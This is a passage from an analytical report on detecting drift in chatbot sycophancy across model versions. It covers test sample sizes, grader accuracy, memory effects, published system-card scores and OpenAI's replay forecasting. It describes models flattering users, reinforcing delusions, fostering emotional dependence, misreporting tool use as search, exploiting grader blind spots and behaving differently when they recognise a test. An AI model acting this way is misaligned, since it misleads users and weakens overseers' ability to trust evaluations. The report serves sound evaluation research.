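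The main weakness of these audits for measuring drift is that the prompts aren't really fixed. Two versions that start from the same seed end up in different conversations, so part of any difference comes from what the auditor happened to write. Running each seed many times can average this out. The auditor also looks for failures and can retry, so a high score shows what the model can be led into, not how often ordinary users would encounter it. A model that recognises the invented user as a test may also behave better than usual. Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, comes closer to measuring a rate. It generates many scenarios for one behaviour, such as Anthropic's example of "delusional sycophancy", to estimate how often that behaviour appears.

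### How many replies a test needs

Chance alone will make two versions score differently, so the tester has to decide in advance how small a change the test should detect. Suppose 5% of the old version's replies are sycophantic and the company wants to notice a rise to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of noticing the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of replies per version is

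n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p1 = 0.05 and p2 = 0.07, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 graded replies for each version.

| Rise to detect | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |
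| 5% to 6% | about 8,200 |
| 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. A two-point rise is also much harder to detect from a starting rate of 50% than from 5%. With ELEPHANT's 2,000 posts by people in the wrong, a tester could detect a rise from 5% to 7% most of the time, but at the 50% rates typical of ELEPHANT scores, the tester could reliably detect only changes of about four and a half points or more. A company that tests 20 behaviours at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm per update, even if nothing has changed.

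The formula assumes that the two sets of replies are independent. A company can often use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those on which the results differ. If 1% of prompts cause only the old version to fail and 3% cause only the new version to fail, about 800 prompts are enough. This advantage disappears if the two versions fail on quite different prompts, which is more likely when the company has retrained from the base model.

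Randomness in the replies also reduces the saving. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent 1,000 of ELEPHANT's prompts three times each to four chatbots' consumer apps. In 75.8% of cases the grader gave all three replies the same label. Agreement was highest for validation (87.5%) and lowest for indirectness (66.5%). Asking the same prompt several times helps to average out the randomness, but it can't replace a wide range of prompts, because a thousand replies to ten questions cover only ten situations.

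### Checking the grader

Versions of GPT-4o graded the replies in SycEval, ELEPHANT and the test by Klem and Peters, but researchers have checked these graders to very different degrees. For SycEval, Fanous and colleagues compared the grader with 20 human classifications in each subject, made by a mathematics undergraduate for one and a doctor for the other. Even if the grader had matched 18 of the 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues had three trained annotators label 450 replies. The grader matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on each measure, and other grader models produced similar scores.

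A grader with 83% accuracy can make drift much harder to detect when sycophancy is rare. If the grader is wrong about 17% of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and 5% of replies are really sycophantic, it will flag 20.3% of replies, most of them wrongly. If the true rate rises to 7%, it will flag 21.6%. Detecting this 1.3-point rise would take about 15,000 replies per version, compared with 2,200 for detecting the true two-point rise with a perfect grader. Improving the grader may therefore cost less than adding prompts. The company also has to keep the same grader, or regrade the old replies when it changes, since a new grader could otherwise produce apparent drift.

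Batzner and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. They suggest that researchers who skip this step use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias". ELEPHANT's annotators partly address this problem, but they applied written criteria, which is different from asking users how a reply struck them. Research by Rehani and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that perceived sycophancy has three components (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), which people dislike to different degrees.

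User perception would be a useful check on tests of tone, which aim partly to predict what will annoy people, but it is a doubtful standard for other tests. Users who most need a candid answer about a quarrel may be the least likely to notice that the chatbot took their side, so a company that waited for users to notice sycophancy would miss the cases that matter most.

### Memory, context and the app itself

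Most tests start with an empty conversation, but a regular user's chatbot may have weeks of history and a stored profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect of this context. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, then put ten personal dilemmas to five models with and without that context. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a reply that suggested no fault counted as sycophantic.

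Without context, the rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile, a summary distilled from the student's conversations, raised the rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The raw conversations had much smaller effects on these three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with raw conversations but did not change significantly with profiles. Neither significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate.

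Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looked the least sycophantic of the five in an empty conversation, but with a memory profile it was far more sycophantic than GPT 5.1. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised the rate for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so learning what a user wants to hear can't be the only cause. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile matters more than the information in it.

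The study used only ten dilemmas, and the researchers built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research because companies don't expose their own memory features to outside developers. Their grader agreed with human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies, but the increases for Gemini and Claude are probably too large to be explained by grading errors. The result means a company could make its chatbot more sycophantic by improving its memory feature, without changing the model, and a test with empty conversations would not detect the change.

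The consumer app can also differ from the version that outsiders usually test. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used the developer interface. They ran ELEPHANT's prompts through both the app and the developer interface of four products. Pooled over all four measures, the sycophancy rate was 81.6% in the ChatGPT app and 63.6% through the developer interface. For Claude it was 63.8% and 45.4%, and for Gemini 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app (60.5%) than through the developer interface (68.3%), mainly because the app told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault far less often (43.0% against 82.3%).

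The design couldn't show which part of the apps caused the differences. System prompts that ask for warmth are a plausible cause, but an earlier comparison of praise in long conversations, by Kirgis and colleagues, found GPT-4o more sycophantic through the developer interface than in ChatGPT. An outsider therefore can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed number of points. A company can avoid the problem by testing the model with the system prompt and memory it will have in the product. Anthropic's Dish, an extension to Petri, similarly runs audits with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

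### Which test would have flagged the April update

Users of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o complained mainly about praise and validation, not factual errors. A test like SycEval could easily have missed this, because a version that called a user a genius might still have defended its algebra as well as its predecessor did. Ye and colleagues cite research by Vennemeyer and colleagues showing that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can adjust one without the other.

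ELEPHANT is closer to the problem. Cheng and colleagues examined datasets like those companies use to teach models what people prefer. In advice conversations, graders marked 38% of the preferred replies as validating, against 33% of the rejected ones. Training on users' approval, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, would push a model in the direction that ELEPHANT measures. But the validation score may not have had much room to rise. Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, which already validated users in about 78% of its replies to requests for general advice, 56 points more than people did. The label is also all or nothing, so a mild "that's understandable" counts as much as telling someone that they are a prophet. The test with both sides of a conflict left more room for the score to rise, since GPT-4o cleared both parties in 40% of cases.

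A simulated-user audit seems the most likely of the three to have raised an alarm. Its judge scores how serious the behaviour is, and a seed about a manic user resembles the made-up message about stopping medication that users sent after the release. It would also have given OpenAI's managers transcripts, which are harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that the model was slightly off. The audit would have needed enough sycophancy seeds, scored separately, because an average over every kind of misbehaviour could have hidden the change. Since the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, the auditor should have given some of its simulated users a stored profile.

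## Comparing versions on the same tests

An offline test such as ELEPHANT or Petri measures drift only when someone runs it on two versions under the same conditions. A developer can do this before every release because it keeps its old models. Outsiders can test only the versions the developer still offers, and for the rest they depend on the developer's published scores.

### The GPT-5 scores

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about three months after the GPT-4o rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on how it trained and tested the new models, was published with the release. It describes the fast model gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, as the successor to an earlier reasoning model, o3. To measure sycophancy, OpenAI ran GPT-4o and the two new models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real user messages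 and could draw out a bad reply.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

The score for gpt-5-main is 64% below GPT-4o's, and early tests on live traffic also suggested a drop in sycophancy. OpenAI describes the scores only as reflecting "the level of sycophancy", so 0.145 could be the share of sycophantic replies or an average of how bad they were. For the sycophancy results, OpenAI doesn't report the number of messages, the grading criteria, a margin of error or a check against human judgement. It did report a human check for the grader that looked for factual errors, which people agreed with 75% of the time.

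If the score is a proportion and OpenAI used 1,000 messages, the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 would be about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. The gap between the two GPT-5 models would be 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The baseline also limits the comparison. OpenAI used the GPT-4o that was live in August 2025, not the April version it withdrew for sycophancy, so the table can't show how far GPT-5 is from that version. It has no score for o3 either, so readers can work out the drift from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main but not the drift in OpenAI's reasoning models.

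### When the test is also the training signal

OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to be less sycophantic by scoring their replies to conversations that resembled real traffic and using the sycophancy score as a reward signal. This was sensible, since the April update had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. But training on the score makes a low score weaker evidence that a model isn't sycophantic, because sycophantic replies that the grader misses are rewarded too.

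In the invented example below, the grader catches nine in ten openly flattering replies but only one in ten replies that leave out a needed criticism.

| | Openly flattering | Leaves out criticism | Really sycophantic | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.100 |
| After training | 2% | 15% | 17% | 0.033 |

The score falls by two-thirds, while real sycophancy falls by less than a sixth.

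Whether this happened with GPT-5 depends on details that OpenAI left out. If the offline test used messages that the model never saw in training, the drop can't come from memorised replies. But the model could still have learned the grader's blind spots, and this could carry over to new messages scored by the same grader. Using a different grader, or better still a group of people, would be a stronger check.

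The offline test also needed checking. After the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The most direct way to find out is to run the new test on the April version. If that version scored about the same as the one before it, the test would be of little use for catching the next regression. OpenAI is probably the only organisation that can still do this, and a score for the April version would have been more useful to readers than the one for gpt-5-thinking.

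### Two versions of one default model

Less than two months after launching GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI updated it without changing its name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version with its 3 October replacement, which was trained with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Most of the scores are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's content policies.

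| Test (higher is better) | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (signs of delusion, psychosis or mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.44 |

OpenAI wrote the emotional reliance and mental health tests after the August version launched, then ran them on that older model. This is the right way to measure drift on a problem that nobody had thought to test before. The tests do not include one for sycophancy. A model could encourage less dependence and still praise every business plan it sees, so the increase from 0.507 to 0.976 is weak evidence about flattery.

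The tests may also overstate the size of the improvement. Failures fell by about 95% on emotional reliance and 90% on mental health, while OpenAI put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory replies at 65–80%. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models each fail on a tenth of all prompts, but on different ones, a test made only of the old model's failures would give the old model a score near 0 and the new model a score near 1, although they are equally good. Such a test is useful for checking a repair but poor at detecting a regression, because it leaves out the prompts that the old model handled well and the new one might not.

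The addendum also shows how hard it is to compare scores from different documents. Both it and the launch card report four tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Gpt-5-main scored 0.934, 0.948, 0.978 and 0.967 in the launch card, and the 15 August version scored 0.926, 0.942, 0.967 and 0.954 in the addendum. All four later scores are slightly lower, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The model may have changed in the eight days after launch, or the test results may vary from run to run.

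### Reading scores across system cards

Later system cards make it harder to compare sycophancy across many versions. The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers nine kinds of disallowed content for four successive models, but sycophancy is not among them. OpenAI also tests mental health and emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users. These tests are closer to sycophancy but don't measure it.

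OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Re-running the old models is good practice because it gives every model in the table the same test on roughly the same date, but readers can't then subtract a score in an old card from one in a new card.

Changing the scoring rule can matter a lot when comparing versions. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, OpenAI found that long answers tended to earn more points, so it began adjusting scores for length and recomputed them for earlier models.

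| HealthBench score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the length adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| After the length adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1, which wrote by far the longest answers, went from the best of the five to the worst. A sycophancy grader could have a similar weakness. If it treated warmth as flattery, for instance, a change in style between versions would look like drift.

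Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model mainly with its predecessor, Opus 5. Its summary describes the results on standard safeguards tests, which include user wellbeing, as "broadly comparable". That phrase could cover either a small rise or a small fall in sycophancy. Readers also cannot compare Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's 0.145 is a score on messages chosen to provoke bad replies, while the 9% that Anthropic reported for personal guidance is a share of real conversations.

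### A precedent from 2023

Outside researchers were comparing versions of ChatGPT's models before sycophancy became the main worry. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the test that drew the most attention, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

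The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. In their view, the March version mostly answered "prime" whatever the number, and the June version mostly answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the default answer rather than a loss of skill. They made a similar point about a drop in usable code. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors.

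Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The critics were right about the test, but GPT-4 had changed, and that was a real problem for developers who relied on its old behaviour.

Sycophancy tests can be lopsided in the same way. If the user is wrong in every prompt, a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score. This matters more now that companies train against agreement, because an update could overshoot and make the chatbot needlessly contrary. OpenAI chose its offline messages because they could draw out a bad reply, so they may not reveal that change either. A fair test of two versions also needs prompts in which the user is right or has done good work, with a separate score for unjustified criticism.

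### The chat product against the developer interface

The most thorough outside comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Princeton University. The team tested both models on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface, using the two model names that OpenAI provides for developers to reach the models running in ChatGPT.

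The test conversations began with 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing test of how chatbots handle users who are losing touch with reality. Five of the openings involved mania or psychosis, five involved conspiracy theories, and the other four were looser explorations of topics such as AI consciousness. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and was instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. Running each opening in four settings produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 replies.

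Research assistants copied each message into the ChatGPT website by hand, using new paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. GPT-5 graded the replies separately. The figures below are the human graders' average total strength per reply, which can exceed 3 because one reply may contain several instances.

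| Behaviour | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Harmful behaviour fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the team tested the models through the developer interface, but by 69% in ChatGPT. A researcher who tested only the developer interface, as most do, would have overstated the improvement for ChatGPT's users.

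Sycophancy, which the graders defined as overt praise, varied much less between the website and the developer interface. GPT-4o's two scores, 1.98 and 1.66, differ by less than the margin of error, and GPT-5's are almost identical. The large differences were in delusions, escalation and referrals to help. One possible reason is that OpenAI had announced a system that may pass sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that it operates through the developer interface.

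This audit is also the best independent support for the drop in OpenAI's system card. ChatGPT's sycophancy score fell from 1.66 to 0.78 (53%) on prompts OpenAI didn't choose, as judged by people it didn't train against. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is somewhat smaller than the 64% drop in OpenAI's offline test. The two figures measure different things, but a smaller drop is what one would expect if training had partly fitted the model to OpenAI's grader.

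GPT-5 was still far from candid, and it praised the user more than it pushed back. Its sycophancy score in ChatGPT was 0.78. Since the mildest instance counts as 1, that means at most 0.78 instances per reply, and fewer if some were strong, though Kirgis and colleagues put it at nearly one per reply.

Averages also hid changes within the conversations. In ChatGPT, the two models referred users to help at almost the same rate overall (0.81 and 0.85), but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, whereas GPT-5 made few at first and most near the end. One assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation went well until about the seventh turn, when the model "switched and started to escalate rapidly". GPT-4o would have ranked ahead on referrals in a test that stopped after four turns, even though its referrals then declined as the user's delusions grew.

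The audit used only fourteen conversations per setting, and its simulated user was unusually suggestible. The assistants who pasted messages into ChatGPT also graded the replies, so they knew which model they were grading. The two human graders' sycophancy scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.21. The main results hold whichever grader is used, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over 280 replies, but the score of a single reply is unreliable. The temporary chats also left out ChatGPT's memory, which may matter because Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles often make models more agreeable.

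### One name, two months apart

SpiralBench's creator ran the same 14 openings through the developer interface in mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues ran theirs in early October and compared the two sets of results using GPT-5's grades for both. GPT-4o behaved about the same on the two dates. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but in October the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar factor. The human graders saw a smaller imbalance in October, about 2.6 to 1.

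Because GPT-4o's results barely moved, the simulated user and the grader probably didn't cause the reversal. The 3 October update is a more likely cause. The team tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that points to whichever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI's own mental health score for that model rose sharply with the update. Many of the openings described mania or delusions, the kind of conversation OpenAI had set out to improve. The timing fits but isn't proof, because the team dates its tests only to early October.

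Kirgis and colleagues went too far in concluding that when a model can change this much under one name, work on testing it is "practically for naught". Their comparison worked because someone had saved the August results, and it detected what was probably a deliberate improvement more than three weeks before OpenAI published its scores. The case better supports using fixed, dated model names, which would have let a researcher run both versions on the same day with the same grader and see whether the model was the cause.

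### Three generations of Gemini

The longest outside series on Google's models comes from an independent researcher. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and collected 8,830 replies. The prompts fell into seven groups, including false premises, claims of authority and open demands for praise. Keough wrote ten examples for each group, and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the rest. Keough tested each model with no extra instructions, with a short instruction not to agree with false premises, and with a longer one that set out steps for reasoning.

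Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded the replies for sycophancy from 1 (neutral or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). With no extra instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for generation 2.0 to 2.64 for generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for generation 3.0.

These averages mix models of different sizes. Generation 2.0 had only the small Flash and Flash-Lite models, while the later two generations also included the larger Pro. Comparing models of the same size is safer, and Keough reports figures by size for the demands for praise, the group that produced the most sycophancy.

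| Average score on demands for praise | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 2.41 | 3.89 | not tested |
| Flash | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |
| Pro | not tested | 4.15 | 3.19 |

The rise and fall remain, so the mix of model sizes doesn't explain them. Flash ended slightly below where it began. Pro improved by almost a full point, but generation 2.0 has no Pro model, so we can't tell whether Pro recovered completely.

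Across all models, adding a short paragraph of instructions lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than the 0.74 by which generation 2.5 had worsened. A company could therefore hide a regression in the model with a better system prompt, or undo a new model's gains with a worse prompt.

The judge also gave each reply a pass/fail verdict on whether it had challenged the user's premise or request. Keough found that about 94% of the 2,155 replies scored as mildly or moderately sycophantic passed. In one exchange, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and Gemini called the user a visionary. The judge gave the reply 5 for sycophancy but still passed it.

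The 94% figure measures how often the Gemini judge's scores disagreed with its own verdicts, not how much sycophancy pass/fail tests miss in general. The judge was also answering a different question each time, so a reply that corrects a false claim but flatters the person who made it deserves both a pass and a high sycophancy score. The finding is still useful for comparing versions, because an update that replaces open agreement with polite, flattering disagreement would improve the pass rate and might not change the average score.

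The use of a Gemini model to grade Gemini models is the obvious objection to the series. Keough ran five checks for it, including comparisons with another company's model and with human raters. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, graded 608 of the replies and gave lower scores than the Gemini judge, by 0.38 for generation 2.0, 0.35 for 2.5 and 0.29 for 3.0. That shift of 0.09 is too small to have produced a rise of 0.74 or a fall of 0.63. (The paper puts the two judges' agreement on verdicts at 93.3%, but its own breakdown averages to about 89%.)

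The check against human raters is much weaker. Five raters judged only 73 replies and found nine sycophantic, and the judge missed three of those. Some of the pass rates also seem to conflict. Keough gives 80–90% for the demands for praise in each generation, but elsewhere gives 57% for the same prompts, both supposedly without extra instructions. The higher figures may average all three kinds of instruction, which would bring them to about 85%. The overall pattern looks sound because it appears in every model size, but the individual pass rates look too unreliable to use.

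### Looking for a trend across the industry

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether newer models are generally more sycophantic than older ones. They reused 60 opening messages they had written for an experiment on how AI advice affects people's choices. There were two messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and the two leaned towards opposite choices. They sent all 60 messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

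All 54 models offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided, but the upward trend among those released since 2024 was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Conlon and Schwardmann estimate that even if this trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. Separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

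The measure needs no correct answer, and because the messages come in pairs, a model can't do well by always preferring one choice. Claude's counts agreed with those of human assistants 79% of the time, more often than the assistants agreed with one another (73%). But that check covered full conversations from the experiment, not the first replies of the 54 models.

The way the researchers handled missing data makes trends harder to see. In 24.4% of cases the reply contained no arguments that Claude could count, and they entered a neutral 50%. Suppose one model gives 70% supporting arguments when it gives any, and a later one gives 80%. If a quarter of the replies from each contain none, the recorded averages are 65% and 72.5%, so a 10-point increase shrinks to 7.5 points. A p-value of 0.136 means that a slope at least this large would turn up fairly often by chance if there were no trend,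 but it is not evidence that sycophancy stayed level.

The messages also leave out most of what went wrong in April 2025. A first reply about an investment gives a model little chance to offer the praise and emotional validation that users complained about, or to give in to pressure later. A chart with one point per model can't show a regression in an update that a company withdrew within days, either.

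*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, a Russian-language article by Vladimir Gubailovsky, reports less encouraging results from a Stanford team that tracked how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The two studies may differ because of their prompts, models or starting dates, and without a shared set of prompts it's hard to say which describes the industry better.

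### How the findings fit together

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, Keough found that Gemini regressed and then recovered, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend. These findings need not conflict, since Keough's three averages alone (1.90, 2.64 and 2.01) fit all three descriptions. Generation 3.0 scored 0.63 better than the version before it, the series as a whole regressed and then recovered, and a straight line fitted through the three points rises by only 0.055 per generation on a scale from 1 to 5, which most people would call no trend.

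A company that compares each release only with the previous one can report an improvement after every bad version, even when the new release only repairs the company's own mistake. OpenAI's published HealthBench scores include an example. After the length adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.4, a gain OpenAI reported, but still 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.

Averaging over companies can hide even more. If one company's models become 10 points less sycophantic in a year and another's become 10 points more sycophantic, the industry average doesn't change, although users of both products would notice a difference. Averaging can also hide differences within one model, such as when an update reduces flattery but not one-sided advice.

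Someone who uses one chatbot mainly needs to know how its current version compares with the last few on the kind of conversation they have with it. OpenAI already publishes a comparison like this for medical answers, covering five successive models with one scoring rule and recomputed scores for the older ones. A similar comparison for sycophancy that included the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would let outsiders check whether the test can detect a known failure and whether later models have avoided it.

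## Replaying real conversations and measuring live traffic

A fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and its prompts may look little like what people type into a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can also use its users' conversations, either by replaying them with an unreleased model and grading the new replies, or by grading a sample of live replies after release. OpenAI has described its replay method in detail, and Anthropic has published sycophancy rates for live conversations.

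### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their replay method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to that message, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
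3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. GPT-5 Thinking grades each new reply for every tracked behaviour. The team freezes the grading instructions and records the resulting rates as its forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

Suppose a user spends six messages describing a quarrel with her sister, then asks in the seventh whether to skip the sister's wedding. The candidate model reads all seven messages and the old model's six replies, then answers the seventh. The grader labels only that answer.

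In the notation used earlier, replay measures S(v2, D1), the new version's behaviour on messages people sent to the old version. Subtracting S(v1, D1) gives the drift, unaffected by changes in what people ask. To forecast live rates, the team must also assume that people will send the new version similar messages.

The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 alone. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. The missing attachments would matter for a study of sycophancy, because someone who wants praise for a novel or a business plan will often upload it. The study also left out the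 Instant models, although the April 2025 regression happened in ChatGPT's default model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was already in use, but the team did not start looking at the real results until the following day.

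Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, and in 13 of these 27 cases the real rate of that content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Direction of change predicted correctly | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
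| Large changes (13 cases) | 12 | 7 |
| All changes (27 cases) | 20 | 16 |

Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed were in extremist content. No model failed any of the extremist-content prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate changed. A sycophancy test that every version passes would have the same weakness.

The team also compared replay with a baseline forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and the registered statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Nine of the rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 since GPT-5.2, which made "no change" hard to beat, and replay was more accurate for only three of them. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 rates that had changed more.

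Replay is more useful for detecting drift than the overall result suggests, because a forecast of "no change" can never reveal a regression. But before launch, a company doesn't know which categories will turn out to have changed a lot, so it has to decide whether to believe a predicted rise.

Typical forecasting errors are large enough to make that decision harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

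To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The messages were the same, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and has since corrected this.

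The choice of which old conversations to replay also matters, because misbehaviour rates vary so much while a single release is in use. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks would probably have worked better.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem because it may change how the model behaves. A model might spot the planted falsehood in a sycophancy test and correct it firmly, but still agree with real users who make similar mistakes.

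Williams and colleagues gave different kinds of conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, including coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs such as an exam-style format. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

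These figures show that a model can identify a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted. In the deception scenarios, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 26.8% of cases. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones.

None of the traditional evaluations in the comparison tested for sycophancy. A Reddit user's account of a family quarrel probably looks more natural to a model than a coding benchmark does, while a formula such as "I think the answer is B" probably looks less natural. A developer could check this by running the same classifier on its sycophancy prompts. If the model recognises nearly all of them as tests, a good score on them is weak evidence of how it treats users.

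### The missed rise in emotional reliance

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours, but not sycophancy. Replay missed a rise in the two closest categories, which were emotional reliance (encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot) and mental health (reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs).

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
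| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecast was for slightly less emotional reliance, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between 10.6 and 32.1 would be more than three standard errors even if each sample had held only 100,000 replies.

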